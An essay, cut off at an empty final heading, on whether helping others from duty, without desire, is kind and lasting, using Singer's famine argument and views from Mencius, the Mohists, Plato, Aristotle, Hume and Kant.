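# Helping Because of an Argument: Whether Altruism Without Desire Can Last, and Whether It Is Kindness

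## What it means to help without wanting to

Altruism is acting to benefit someone else for that person's sake. The French philosopher Auguste Comte introduced the word in print in 1851 (Piaia Mendonca Junior, 2023, *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*). He derived it from the Italian *altrui*, "of or to others", and used it to mean the opposite of egoism. Some people help because an argument has persuaded them that they ought to, and some of them never come to want to help, although most people picture an altruist as someone who does. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what such help is worth, how it affects the helper and whether it lasts.

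Suppose three people each give a tenth of their income to strangers in another country, and the recipients can't tell the three gifts apart. Anna gives because she cares about the strangers. When she hears news of a failed harvest, she is upset and sends money. Ben used to give nothing. Then he read an argument that he ought to give, could find no fault in it and set up a monthly payment. Over the next year or so, he came to care what happened to the recipients. Clara read the same argument, found it just as convincing and set up the same payment. She believes that the strangers' lives matter as much as anyone's, but the belief has not made her care about them.

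### The argument Ben and Clara read

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. An online *Study Guide* to the essay lays out the reasoning in four premises and a conclusion, which come to this:

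1. It is very bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medicine.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities money they would otherwise spend on themselves.
3. They could do without many of those purchases and lose nothing of moral significance.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad, at no morally significant cost, ought to do it.
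5. So people in rich countries ought to give that money instead of spending it on such things.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Singer supports with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but the walker plainly ought to do it anyway. Singer adds that the duty is no weaker when the child is far away, or when other people could help but don't.

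Singer prefers a stronger principle, on which people ought to prevent bad things unless doing so means sacrificing something of *comparable* moral importance. Donors would then have to give until the next gift hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. A tenth of one's income is usually far less than this, so Ben and Clara seem to be following the weaker principle, or doing less than the stronger one requires. In a later postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that a person could consider dressing fashionably morally significant without being obviously irrational, and so escape most of the duty under the weaker principle. Clara's argument is good, but she could one day meet an objection she cannot answer.

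Singer's argument is normative, meaning that its conclusion is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. None of its premises mentions the giver's feelings, and its conclusion doesn't require any. Singer holds that giving to famine relief is a duty, not something "charitable" or "generous", and that failing to give is wrong. He ends the essay by saying that taking the conclusion seriously means acting on it. As compensation, he offers the donor the satisfaction of a life in which theory and practice are coming together, which Clara could have without any affection for refugees.

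We should also expect such an argument to produce donors like Clara. The *Study Guide* observes that seeing a child drown has an emotional impact that abstract knowledge of distant suffering lacks, but holds that the reasons to help are just as strong in both cases. If so, the argument is most needed when people don't feel moved to help. Outside the classroom, Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, credits the essay with inspiring the modern movement of that name.

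### What moves each of them

Anna's motive is direct care. She wants these people's good for its own sake, not because morality requires it of her. Clara acts on a duty motive, giving because she judges that she is obliged to.

A more general desire may lie behind that judgement, the desire to do whatever is right because it is right. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* moral desire. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the label with an example from the logician W. V. Quine. "I want a sloop" can mean that the speaker wants a particular boat, or that they want some sloop or other. Moral desires can differ in the same way. One person wants to feed these refugees, which happens to be right. Another wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and on learning that it is feeding refugees, wants that too, as a means. If the second person became convinced that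 the right thing was to fund a museum, they would fund the museum instead.

Ben began where Clara did and ended up with Anna's motive. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) describes a model of James Dreier's that fits Ben well. In this model, a person's desire to *have* the right desires produces ordinary desires, which then no longer depend on it. Ben's wish to be good led him to want the strangers to live, but he does not want this as a means to being good. The model shows that such a history makes sense, but not how often arguments have this effect on people.

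People also differ in whether they endorse their motives, that is, whether they approve, on reflection, of being moved by them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt did most to make this idea central. Clara might reflect on her giving and be glad that a sound argument can move her, or she might pay every month as if it were a fine. Anna's warmth does not guarantee that she endorses her motive either, since she might think herself soft-hearted and wish that the news did not affect her so easily.

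### Whether Clara counts as an altruist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* contrasts two people. One returns a borrowed book on the promised day simply to keep a promise, which is a moral motive but not an altruistic one. The other acts altruistically by giving a friend a book, thinking the friend will enjoy it. Clara doesn't fit neatly with either. Like the borrower, she is doing what she believes she is obliged to do, but she believes she is obliged to benefit somebody because that person is in need.

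Whether Clara counts as an altruist depends on the definition. On the standard account in the research literature, which Piaia Mendonca Junior rejects, an altruistic motive is an *ultimate* desire to increase other people's welfare, meaning one that serves no further desire. Clara fails this test if she wants the strangers fed only as a way of doing right. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, begin with a definition used by economists, on which an act is altruistic if it benefits someone else at a loss to the agent. They find this too loose, because it would make me an altruist if I left a cherished book on a bus by mistake and a stranger took it home and enjoyed it. So they also require that the agent aim to benefit someone else at a loss to themselves, and reasonably expect both the benefit and the loss. They see no need for the word "ultimate". Clara meets these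 conditions, though Schefczyk and Peacock go on to argue that "altruism" is partly evaluative, so no list of descriptive conditions will capture it.

Clara certainly helps, and she means to. The remaining dispute is whether she does it for the strangers' *sake*, and I doubt that choosing a definition can settle it.

### Two senses of wanting

Someone may object that the example is confused. Nobody forced Clara to give, and she set up the payment on purpose, so she must have wanted to.

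In one sense she did want to help. In a passage of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that Pigden quotes at length in *A Niggle at Nagel*, Thomas Nagel wrote that whenever someone intentionally pursues a goal, we may say that the person desires it. But he added that we may say so simply because the person is pursuing it, and that this does not explain what started the pursuit. Philippa Foot agreed, writing that "desire" used like this "indicates a motivational direction and nothing more". Everyone who acts on purpose has a desire in this thin sense, including the patient who keeps a dental appointment. If helping without wanting to meant helping without a thin desire, nobody would ever have done it.

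By "desire", people usually mean something stronger than thin desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I don't want to do this, but I think I ought to" is a sensible remark. It would be a contradiction if thin desire were the only kind. To frame the dispute, we need the notion of an own desire, one that the agent has and stands behind, and we need to specify what that desire is for. Clara has no own desire for the strangers' good, but she may very well have an own desire to do right. If so, it is misleading to say flatly that she acts without any desire of her own.

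Nagel also concluded that a belief can move someone to act without any independent desire helping to cause the action. Pigden thinks the passage does not prove this. The rival view, associated with David Hume, is that beliefs move us only with the help of desires. Pigden thinks the passage defeats at most one rather silly argument for that view, and only if our ordinary idea of desire is not a causal one. Even if Pigden is right and some real desire moves Clara, the puzzle about her remains, because that desire is most likely the wish to do right, and a person with that wish can still be indifferent to the people she helps.

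The idea of thin desire also tempts people into a bad argument for psychological egoism, the doctrine that all human action ultimately aims at the agent's own good. The argument is that everyone does what they want, so everyone, including Clara, is selfish. As Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1958) points out, it is a truism that my motives are mine, but that doesn't show what they aim at. A parent who saves money so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death wants something the parent will not live to enjoy. Egoists often respond that people help for the pleasure of having helped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while defending egoism, stopped to save some piglets from drowning and then explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg's reply, as quoted in Hauptli's supplement to the essay, is that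 Lincoln's satisfaction "presupposes that he had a preexisting desire for something other than his own happiness". This doesn't prove that anyone is ever altruistic, but it means that egoists need evidence, for instance that people stop caring about others once doing so no longer serves their own welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, such evidence "has not been forthcoming".

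### Three charges against Clara

One complaint is that Clara's help is hollow. Her money helps people, but kindness involves caring about the person one helps, and she does not. Her lack of care is less noticeable in a bank transfer than it would be in a visit. The *Altruism* entry describes a hypothetical case of someone like Clara, Kant's man whose sorrows have extinguished his sympathy. He volunteers to read to the blind, but the entry remarks that he could not pass on a love of literature.

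Another complaint is that the argument subjugates her. A person is subjugated when an authority, another person or an idea governs their conduct without their endorsement. Following the argument could require her to give up a great deal, since Singer accepts that, as the world stands, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

Critics also say that her help is unstable. They argue that because she gives in response to an argument, she could stop if she heard a better one. Without affection to keep her giving, they add, she may be the first to quit when money is short or she is tired.

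People who dislike Clara's way of giving tend to make these three charges together, but the charges are about different things and need different evidence. Whether unfeeling help is hollow depends on what kindness is, so a survey of donors could not settle it. Whether she is subjugated depends on what she would say about her own motives after honest reflection. Finding out whether donors like her give up sooner than others would require following them for years. Any one of the charges could be true without the other two, as we can see by imagining the rest of Clara's life in different ways.

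Suppose she fully approves of being moved by the argument and keeps giving for forty years, through a divorce, two recessions and several clever rebuttals of the argument. Nobody controls her, and her giving is steady. If kindness requires care, though, her giving has lacked kindness the whole time. Lillehammer describes a smaller case in which duty guides someone whose feelings have lapsed. A woman who is tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She is indifferent to her husband's feelings for the moment, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her standing wish to do right keeps her from it. The case is invented, so it shows only that this can happen.

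Suppose the critics are mistaken about kindness, and treating a stranger's need as reason enough to act is already a way of acting for the stranger's sake. The *Altruism* entry offers some support for this. You come across an off-putting man in a public place who seems to be in pain, you judge that you ought to offer help, and you offer it. Your recognition of his need explains what you did, and "I wanted to help him" adds nothing. On this view, Clara's help is not hollow. Suppose it is also permanent, because she learned the principle so young that no argument can now dislodge it. But she hates the principle, and after thinking it through, she would much rather live by something else. Being unable to do so is a form of subjugation, and it is worse because it is permanent.

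She might instead see the strangers' need as reason enough to help, and be content to live by it, until one evening she reads an objection to premise 4 that she cannot answer and cancels the payment. Her help was unstable, but while it lasted it was freely given and for the strangers' sake. People who help out of warmth can stop too. The same entry describes a novelist who reads to blind people because she loves books and wants to share them, and who may give it up if she stops enjoying it. If she does, the reading she has already done for them will still have been kind.

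## Mencius, Plato and Aristotle on doctrine and feeling

The three charges against Clara are more than two thousand years old. In the fourth century BCE, the Confucian teacher Mencius argued that imposing morality on people from outside would injure them. Plato warned that young people who learn to argue soon lose the convictions they grew up with, and Aristotle said that someone who finds it painful to give is not generous. Each was criticising someone slightly different from Clara.

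### Carving people into shape

Mencius lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE, according to Eno (2016), a translation of the *Mencius*, the book his followers compiled. One of his opponents, Gaozi, thought that human nature was neither good nor bad. Gaozi said that people make benevolence and righteousness out of human nature as a carver makes cups and bowls out of willow wood. Mencius asked whether the carver could follow the wood's natural grain or had to hack it and, if he had to hack it, whether we must also hack people to make them benevolent. He added that talk like Gaozi's would lead the world to destroy benevolence and righteousness.

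This is an early version of the charge that moral doctrine subjugates people, but the argument is weak. Eno, in a note on the passage, says only that Mencius has found a flaw in the analogy. Chong (2007), in *Debating human nature*, points out that to be consistent with the analogy Mencius should have spoken of violence to people's *nature*, not to people. The difference matters because learning to read also goes against a small child's inclinations, yet few adults feel that it injured them. Whether a doctrine has subjugated Clara depends on whether she now approves of living by it, and she could approve even if her teachers had to work against her inclinations.

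Mencius thought people could be taught to be good without doing violence to their nature. He said that everyone has a sense of commiseration, which is the seed of benevolence. He compared people to barley, which ripens well or badly depending on the soil, the rain and the farmer's work. He also said that what is right pleases his heart as meat pleases his mouth. If he was correct, Clara has the seed of care like everyone else, and something has kept it from growing.

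Gaozi agreed that benevolence comes from within, but he thought that righteousness comes from outside. He loved his own little brother but not the little brother of a man from Qin, so he took that love to come from within himself. But he treated old people from Chu as elders just as he did those from his home town, because he was responding to their age, which was external to him. Mencius replied that he liked a Qin man's roast meat as much as his own, and asked whether his taste for roast meat was therefore external. The reply is better than it may seem, because a response to a fact about other people can be the same whoever they are and still be one's own. Clara could say this about her response to strangers' need, though Mencius enjoyed the meat and she feels nothing comparable.

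### The Mohists and Yi Zhi's two roots

Mencius's main rivals included the Mohists, the followers of Mozi, who was active in the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi*, they held that people should be concerned for everyone's welfare without distinguishing between self and other, or associates and strangers. Translators call this "universal love", "impartial concern" or "impartial care".

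One Mohist argument for impartial care, in the chapter that appears as the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love III*, answers the objection that such care sounds good but is of no use. A partial man asks himself how he could possibly look after a friend as he looks after himself, and lets the friend go hungry, while an impartial man feeds his friend. Someone putting on armour for a battle he may not survive, or leaving on a mission to distant states from which he may not return, must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of these two men. The Mohists thought that nobody would be foolish enough to choose the partial man, not even someone who rejects impartial care in conversation. They concluded that such critics' choices contradict what they say. In the same chapter, they also argued that a devoted son who wants other people to treat his parents well should begin by treating theirs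 well.

The argument about the two men shows that impartial care is useful to the people who receive it, but it leaves out other possible guardians. A Confucian who loves his own family most would still feed a friend's children, and many parents would prefer him to a strictly impartial guardian, who might give their children's dinner to hungrier children. A parent can also want an impartial guardian without becoming impartial himself. The Mohists did have a view about how people could change. In *Mohism and Motivation*, Fraser (2008) argues against the common opinion that their moral psychology was crude. Discussing the chapters on impartial care, Fraser explains that the Mohists relied on people's wish to follow their superiors, backed by rewards and punishments, and expected success within a generation.

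Others raised the charge of instability, doubting that ordinary people could keep following Mozi's teaching. Xie (2022), in *One or Two Roots?*, quotes a complaint from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* that people cannot endure so thorough a rejection of what is in their own hearts. Even if Mozi himself could endure it, on this view, that does not help everyone else.

Mencius made his own criticism in an exchange, through a go-between, with a Mohist named Yi Zhi. Mohists favoured cheap funerals, yet Yi Zhi had buried his parents lavishly, and Mencius said that by Yi Zhi's own standards he had treated them dishonourably. Yi Zhi replied that people should love everyone equally, but begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether he really believed that people could love a neighbour's child as much as a brother's. He said that Heaven gives each thing one root and that Yi Zhi was giving it two.

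Mencius then told a story. In ancient times, people threw their dead parents into ditches. When they passed by some days later, they saw foxes and flies feeding on the bodies, and sweat broke out on their brows, which was not for show. They went home for shovels and baskets and covered the bodies. Mencius said that if they were right to do so, then dutiful children are right to bury their parents. When the go-between repeated this to Yi Zhi, he stared blankly and then conceded the point.

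David Nivison, a modern scholar of Chinese thought whom Xie quotes, suggested that Yi Zhi was trying to follow both his own heart and some doctrines that had nothing to do with it. Under the doctrines he should have buried his parents cheaply, but he followed his heart and buried them well. Other readers understand the two roots differently. The twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi thought the trouble was undifferentiated love itself, which puts parents on a level with passers-by. Jiang (2020), in *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtues in Mencius' Political Philosophy*, reports Jeffrey Riegel's view that Yi Zhi had split a love that is naturally whole. Mencius's sentence is too brief to rule out any of these readings. But Nivison's fits the funeral well, and Clara could be in the same predicament if her beliefs about strangers have no connection with anything she feels.

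The story offers some support for the charge of instability. Yi Zhi set his doctrine aside once because of his feelings and once because of a few remarks from Mencius. But he set aside only a rule about funerals. Nobody reports that he stopped caring about strangers, and Xie thinks the case that he left Mohism is weak.

It is also unclear whether Mencius relied on only one root. Nivison himself raised the possibility that morality needs two sources, a public one set out in words and a motivation inside us. Jiang argues that Mencius relied on two feelings, family affection and a general sympathy for anyone in distress, and that these can conflict. In one of Jiang's examples, the father of the legendary sage-king Shun has killed a man. Mencius thought that Shun would give up the throne without regret, carry his father far away and hide with him there.

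### King Xuan's ox

Mencius did give reasoning the role of extending a feeling that someone already had. When King Xuan of Qi asked whether he was capable of protecting his people, Mencius said yes, citing a story he had heard from a courtier. The king had seen an ox being led to slaughter so that its blood could be used to consecrate a new bell. He told his attendants to spare it because he could not bear to see it whimpering like an innocent man going to execution. When they asked whether to cancel the ceremony, he told them to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy, but Mencius told him that he had acted out of compassion, and had let the sheep die because he had seen the ox and not the sheep.

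He then applied the point to government. Nobody would believe a man who said he could lift half a ton but not a feather. Likewise, a king who is kind to an ox can be kind to his people, so if he leaves them unprotected, he is unwilling rather than unable to protect them.

According to Nivison, whom Jiang quotes, Mencius took *tui*, the Chinese word for extending, from Mohist logic, where it means getting someone to grant a thing because it is the same as something they already accept. Such an argument doesn't by itself lead to kindness, since a king who noticed that he treated an ox better than his subjects could become consistent by slaughtering the ox. Mencius could expect the argument to make the king kinder to his subjects only because the king felt compassion and was glad to hear it praised. *Normative theory in the Mencius*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, makes the related point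 that Mencius tries to show that the king has what it takes to be a good ruler, and assumes that he ought to be one. Singer, by contrast, tries to establish the "ought" by argument.

The king's compassion was also limited to the animal he could see. He spared the ox in front of him at the expense of a sheep he hadn't seen. Mencius saw no harm in this and said it is why a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen. But people starving in another country are like the sheep, because the readers Singer wrote for had not seen them.

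Eno recounts that Mencius accepted a high post in Qi in about 314 BCE. Soon afterwards Qi went to war to conquer the neighbouring state of Yan, and Mencius resigned in despair. One ruler is hardly a fair test of Mencius's method, but the case shows that someone can feel compassion, follow the argument for extending it and still not extend it very far.

### Plato's adopted son

Plato worried about what argument does to convictions that people already have. In book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates and his companion Glaucon plan an education for the rulers of an ideal city that leads up to dialectic, or inquiry by question and answer. Socrates says that dialectic as people currently practise it makes them lawless, and that we should forgive them for it. He explains why with a comparison.

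Socrates imagines a boy who grows up in a large, rich family, surrounded by flatterers. As long as he believes that the couple who raised him are his parents, he honours them more than he honours the flatterers, and he is less likely to disobey them in anything important. As a man, he learns that he is not their child, and he cannot find his real parents. Socrates guesses that he will neglect the couple, listen to the flatterers and live as they do, unless he has an exceptionally good disposition.

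The couple stand for what we learn in childhood about what is just and honourable, and the flatterers for pleasures that tempt us to act otherwise. Decent people resist these pleasures as long as they still honour what their parents taught them. Then someone asks such a person, "What is the honourable?" He gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver, and the questioner refutes it. After many refutations of different kinds, he comes to believe that what he called honourable is no more honourable than base. The same happens with the just and the good. He no longer feels bound by his old principles and cannot find the true ones, just as the young man could not find his real parents, so the only life left to him is the one that flatters his desires.

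Socrates adds that teenagers make this worse because they treat argument as a sport, and enjoy pulling people apart with it as puppies enjoy tearing at things. After refuting many people and losing many arguments themselves, they distrust everything they used to believe, and philosophy gets a bad reputation.

Plato's remedy is to control who studies dialectic, and when. Children learn arithmetic and geometry through play, because people don't retain what they are forced to learn. Two or three years of physical training follow. From twenty, the best students combine their separate subjects into one connected view. At thirty, those who have also proved steady in war and their other duties begin five years of dialectic. They then spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices, where their elders watch whether temptation sways them. At fifty, those who remain go on to study the good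 itself and take turns governing.

Plato's warning applies at least as much to people whose moral convictions came with their upbringing as to people like Clara. The young man in the comparison grew up honouring his parents, rather than reasoning his way into it, and stopped when he learned a fact about them. People like him may be worse prepared than Clara, who has at least examined an argument. Plato does not recommend avoiding argument, either. Earlier in book VII, Socrates says that someone who cannot defend an account of the good against every objection does not know the good.

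The young man also reasons badly. The couple brought him up, so he still has cause to honour them. Similarly, failing to define the honourable does not show that nothing is honourable, and if Clara one day cannot answer an objection to premise 4, it won't follow that she has no reason to help anyone. Plato, however, was describing what people tend to do, and his evidence is a comparison and his impression of Athenian youth.

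Plato's fully educated rulers resemble Clara in one respect. They would rather study philosophy, and they take their turn governing because the city needs them to, without thinking it a fine way to spend their time. When Glaucon objects earlier in the book that it is unjust to make them live a worse life than they could, Socrates answers that they owe the city for their education and, being just, will accept a just demand. Plato thus ascribes a motive of duty to the best people in his city.

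### Aristotle on giving gladly

Aristotle, Plato's student, agreed that training has to come before argument. At the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that habit must prepare a student's soul as a farmer prepares soil for seed. Mencius also compared moral development to growing crops.

Aristotle's account of generosity comes closest to the charge of hollowness. A generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, because it is a fine thing to do, and gives with pleasure or at least without pain. Aristotle says that someone who is pained by giving is not generous, because such a person would prefer the money to the fine act. He similarly contrasts the virtuous person, whose desires agree with good judgement, with the self-controlled person, who judges correctly and acts on that judgement against strong contrary desires. Strictly, self-control concerns desires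 for food, drink and sex, but he allows that people can also show or lack it about money. So if two people make the same gift, one gladly and the other with pain, only the first acts from generosity.

This supports the charge against someone who hates parting with the money. It applies less clearly to Clara. She doesn't care about the strangers, but she may not mind paying either, and then she gives without pain. Moreover, Aristotle's generous person takes pleasure in giving well, and his account of generosity doesn't require direct care for the recipient. Such care appears in his discussion of friendship, where he says that we should wish our friends good for their own sake.

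Aristotle's contrast also leaves open whether help from duty lasts, because the self-controlled person can change. He says we become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, and he quotes the poet Evenus, who wrote that long practice eventually becomes a person's nature. Someone who starts by forcing herself to give may, after some years, give gladly. Ben's history would be an example if the monthly payments helped him to care. Aristotle doesn't say how often this happens, and a person who resents every payment might only become more resentful.

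Aristotle also says that self-controlled people resist appetite but can be easy to persuade, and he prefers them in this respect to obstinate people, who won't listen to reason. He considers it a defect to stick to all of one's opinions, including the false ones. His example is Neoptolemus, a young warrior in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to deceive a wounded man, but he later abandons the plan because he takes pleasure in telling the truth, and Aristotle praises him for it. By this standard, Clara's openness to argument is a fault only if bad arguments move her as easily as good ones.

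## Hume, Kant and Schiller on helping from duty

When Mencius argued with King Xuan, he could count on the king's compassion. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that every successful moral argument depends on some such feeling, because reasoning moves people only if they already care about something. Immanuel Kant thought instead that reason could move people by itself, and that helping from duty has a worth that helping out of warm feeling lacks. The poet and dramatist Friedrich Schiller accepted the main points of Kant's ethics but complained that it treats our feelings as servants.

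### Why Hume thinks reason alone moves nobody

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that the impulse to act comes from a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, and that reasoning only directs it. He therefore rejects the moralists' long-standing view that reason and passion are rivals and that people should side with reason. Some reasoning works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will settle it. Other reasoning discovers causes and effects. Learning that a certain berry causes stomach ache affects what I do because I dislike stomach aches. Facts about causes and effects cannot move someone who is indifferent to both.

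Having denied that reason can move us by itself, Hume infers that it cannot restrain a passion either. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us by itself. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratched finger is not going against reason, and neither is a person who would accept total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. Hume is not recommending selfishness, since he thinks reason requires neither selfishness nor generosity.

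If Hume is right, the argument that Clara read must have connected with something she already wanted. Most likely she wanted to do right, and the argument showed her that giving is a way to do it. Hume says that when we want something only as a means and find out that it won't work, we become indifferent to it. A convincing objection to premise 4 would then end Clara's interest in giving, as her critics predict.

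But Hume also describes calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which are real desires but can cause so little emotion that people mistake them for reason. We know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Clara might therefore have some benevolence towards the strangers without noticing it. We could test this by convincing her that giving is permissible but not required. If she kept paying, she would be more like Anna than she thinks.

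As Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, later in the *Treatise*, this account of motives also tells us something about morality:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone cannot have this influence.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience, since the thought that an act is unjust often deters people from doing it. He says that the only way to escape the conclusion is to deny the second premise, but there seems to be another way. Common experience may show only that moral judgements move people who already wish to do right. If so, a moral judgement could be a conclusion of reason and influence action with the help of that wish, just as a belief about berries does with the help of a dislike of stomach ache. Clara could have reasoned her way to her belief and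 still have needed a desire in order to act on it. Bernard Williams later built on the second premise, which remains in dispute.

Hume also suggests that a conviction reached by argument can fade even without a counterargument. He says that difficult reasoning can silence an opponent without convincing him, and that its conclusions seem to vanish when we leave the study, "like the phantoms of the night". The problem is worse with long arguments, because we must keep the first steps in mind until the end. He hopes that moral reasoning will do better, since morality interests us more than any other subject. Clara has two further advantages, a short argument and a monthly payment that goes out whether or not she is thinking about it.

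### Hume's circle

The part of the *Treatise* that bears most directly on hollowness is an argument that the sense of duty cannot be the original motive of any virtue. When we praise an action, as Hume puts it in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, we are really praising the motive behind it. We can't observe motives directly, so we treat actions as signs of them. The argument then goes like this:

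1. An action is virtuous only because of a virtuous motive.
2. Suppose that the motive which first makes some action virtuous is regard for that action's virtue.
3. Nobody can have regard for an action's virtue unless the action is already virtuous.
4. By the first step, it is already virtuous only if there is a virtuous motive for it.
5. So that motive must be something other than regard for the action's virtue, which contradicts the supposition.

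Hume describes a man who comforts the afflicted and extends his bounty "even to the greatest strangers". We admire his actions as proofs of his humanity. He may also notice that they are admirable, but that thought is secondary, since there would be nothing to admire without the humanity. Hume also says that we blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows that he lacks natural affection. He thinks that caring for children could not be a duty if such affection were not also a duty.

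Hume allows that people can act from duty alone. He concludes only that human nature must contain some other motive for each virtue, and a particular person may lack that motive. Someone who finds no trace of a common virtuous motive in his heart "may hate himself upon that account" and do what the motive would have led him to do, in order to acquire it by practice or at least to hide its absence from himself. Hume adds that an ungrateful man can be pleased to perform grateful actions and think he has done his duty. He explains that we are so used to treating actions as signs of motives that we attend to the actions and forget the motives.

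This is an early and unflattering description of someone like Clara. Her payments are signs of a humanity she doesn't have. If she hopes to acquire it by practice, she wants to become like Ben. But people who lack a feeling might act from duty for reasons other than self-hatred. Clara may not mind lacking the feeling, and may simply think that the strangers need the money.

The circle argument depends on its first step. Singer's argument implies that giving is right because it prevents great suffering with little sacrifice, whatever the giver's motive. If Clara gives because she believes this, she isn't relying on any earlier virtue in the act, so her reasoning isn't circular. Hume could answer that her reason shows the act to be useful, or even required, but not virtuous. Her giving could then still be called hollow, but that charge would be separate from the question of whether she ought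 to give.

Hume's own treatment of justice also makes duty look more respectable as a motive. Suppose someone has lent me money and asks for it back. Hume looks for a natural motive for repaying it. He rejects self-interest because it often tempts us to be dishonest. Concern for the public interest is too remote to move most people, and a secret loan may not affect the public at all. Kindness to the lender can't explain it either, since he may be my enemy, or a miser who would never use the money. Hume concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions. Yet he agrees that for a civilised person, regard for justice is a sufficient reason to repay. So on his own account, people do one important kind of good act because it is right, and few of us think less of borrowers who repay without any affection for the lender.

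Hume would probably also judge Clara less harshly than the neglectful father. He denies that anyone loves mankind merely as such. Anybody's misery affects us when it is near and we picture it vividly, but most strangers are far away and we don't picture their misery that way. He says our sense of duty follows the usual strength of our feelings, so we think people ought to put their children before their nephews, and their cousins before strangers. By this standard, Clara's indifference to people abroad is ordinary, whereas a father's indifference to his child is a fault. The same standard counts against Singer's view that distance makes no difference to duty. But Hume does say that the rich are obliged to share some of their surplus with people in need.

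### Kant's shopkeeper and his friend of humanity

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence and courage can make a bad person more dangerous, and a good will would keep its value even if bad luck prevented it from achieving anything. To find out what a good will is, Kant compares people who all do what duty requires but have different motives.

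Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. Where there is plenty of trade, fair prices are good for business, so Kant sees no need to suppose that the shopkeeper charges them on principle or out of love for his customers. Kant concludes that he does what duty requires out of self-interest.

A person's motive is harder to identify when he enjoys doing his duty. Kant says some people are so sympathetic that they delight in spreading joy, without vanity or thought of gain. He claims that their kind acts, however amiable, have no true moral worth. He compares them to acts done from a love of honour, which, when it happens to serve the common good, "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem".

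Kant then asks us to imagine the same friend of humanity after grief has clouded his mind. He still has the means to help people, but their distress no longer touches him, because he has enough of his own. Without any inclination to help, he tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them solely from duty. Kant says the act now has authentic moral worth for the first time. He adds a man who was never sympathetic, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. If this man helps from duty, he shows a worth far higher than that of a good-natured temperament. Of Kant's characters, this man is the most like Clara.

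For Kant, an action has moral worth when the agent does it because it is a duty. That worth lies in the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and not in the results. An act such as the shopkeeper's fair pricing can therefore be right and useful but have no moral worth. To ask about an act's moral worth is to ask what credit the person's will deserves for it. Kant gives no credit for a naturally warm heart, because nobody gets one by willing it.

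Beiser (2005), in *Dispute with Kant*, agrees with modern Kantians such as Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron that, for Kant, an act can have moral worth even if the agent wants to do it. Readers often think Kant rules this out, but duty can be my only reason for doing something that I would also enjoy. Kant removes the grieving man's sympathy so that we can see what else moves him. Even so, if sympathy is all that moves the original friend of humanity, Kant denies his help moral worth, and many people find that hard to accept.

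### Sympathy and luck

Part of Kant's case against relying on sympathy concerns stability. He says it isn't enough for conduct to agree with the moral law, because unless the agent acts for the law's sake, the agreement is "only contingent and precarious". Motives unrelated to morality will now and then produce right acts, but will more often produce wrong ones. Kant's later *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* applies the point explicitly to sympathy. When someone needs sympathy, ambition or self-love to make them do the right thing, it is an accident that the motive agrees with the law, and the same motive could equally well lead them to violate it.

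King Xuan's pity for the ox is an example, at least for anyone who thinks the sheep's life mattered as much. He felt sorry for the ox he saw and had a sheep killed in its place. A teacher who passes a weeping student who should have failed, and so deprives a quieter student of a scholarship, also acts from sympathy. Kant offers no evidence that such cases outnumber the good ones, and "more often" seems exaggerated if he means it to apply to sympathy as well as greed.

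Kant's argument also concerns a different kind of stability from the one Clara's critics have in mind. They ask whether she will still be giving in ten years, while Kant asks whether a motive reliably leads to the right act. A sympathetic person who faithfully helped the wrong people for forty years would be unstable in his sense. Someone who acts from duty does what they *believe* to be their duty, so if the belief is wrong, conscientiousness will lead them to act wrongly, with no sympathy to hold them back.

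Kant would answer that people seldom go badly wrong about duty. On his view, the moral law requires us to act only in ways that we could will everyone to act. Suppose I am in difficulties and consider making a promise I don't mean to keep. I can't will that everyone in difficulties do the same, because nobody would then believe promises and making them would be pointless. Kant says that applying this test takes no great cleverness, and that a philosopher has no better principle to rely on and is easily confused by irrelevant considerations. He contrasts this principle with a policy of honesty based on prudence, which a person may abandon as soon as lying is to their advantage.

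This is a reply to Plato's worry about young people whom a questioner talks out of their principles. If everyone already has the principle of morality, a clever opponent can confuse them about it but can't take it away. Clara, however, learned her duty from an essay, and the essay's conclusion is more specific and more disputed than a ban on lying promises. Kant does think we have a duty to help others where we can. Clara can still rely on that duty if premise 4 fails, though it doesn't require her to give a tenth of her income.

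### A law one gives oneself

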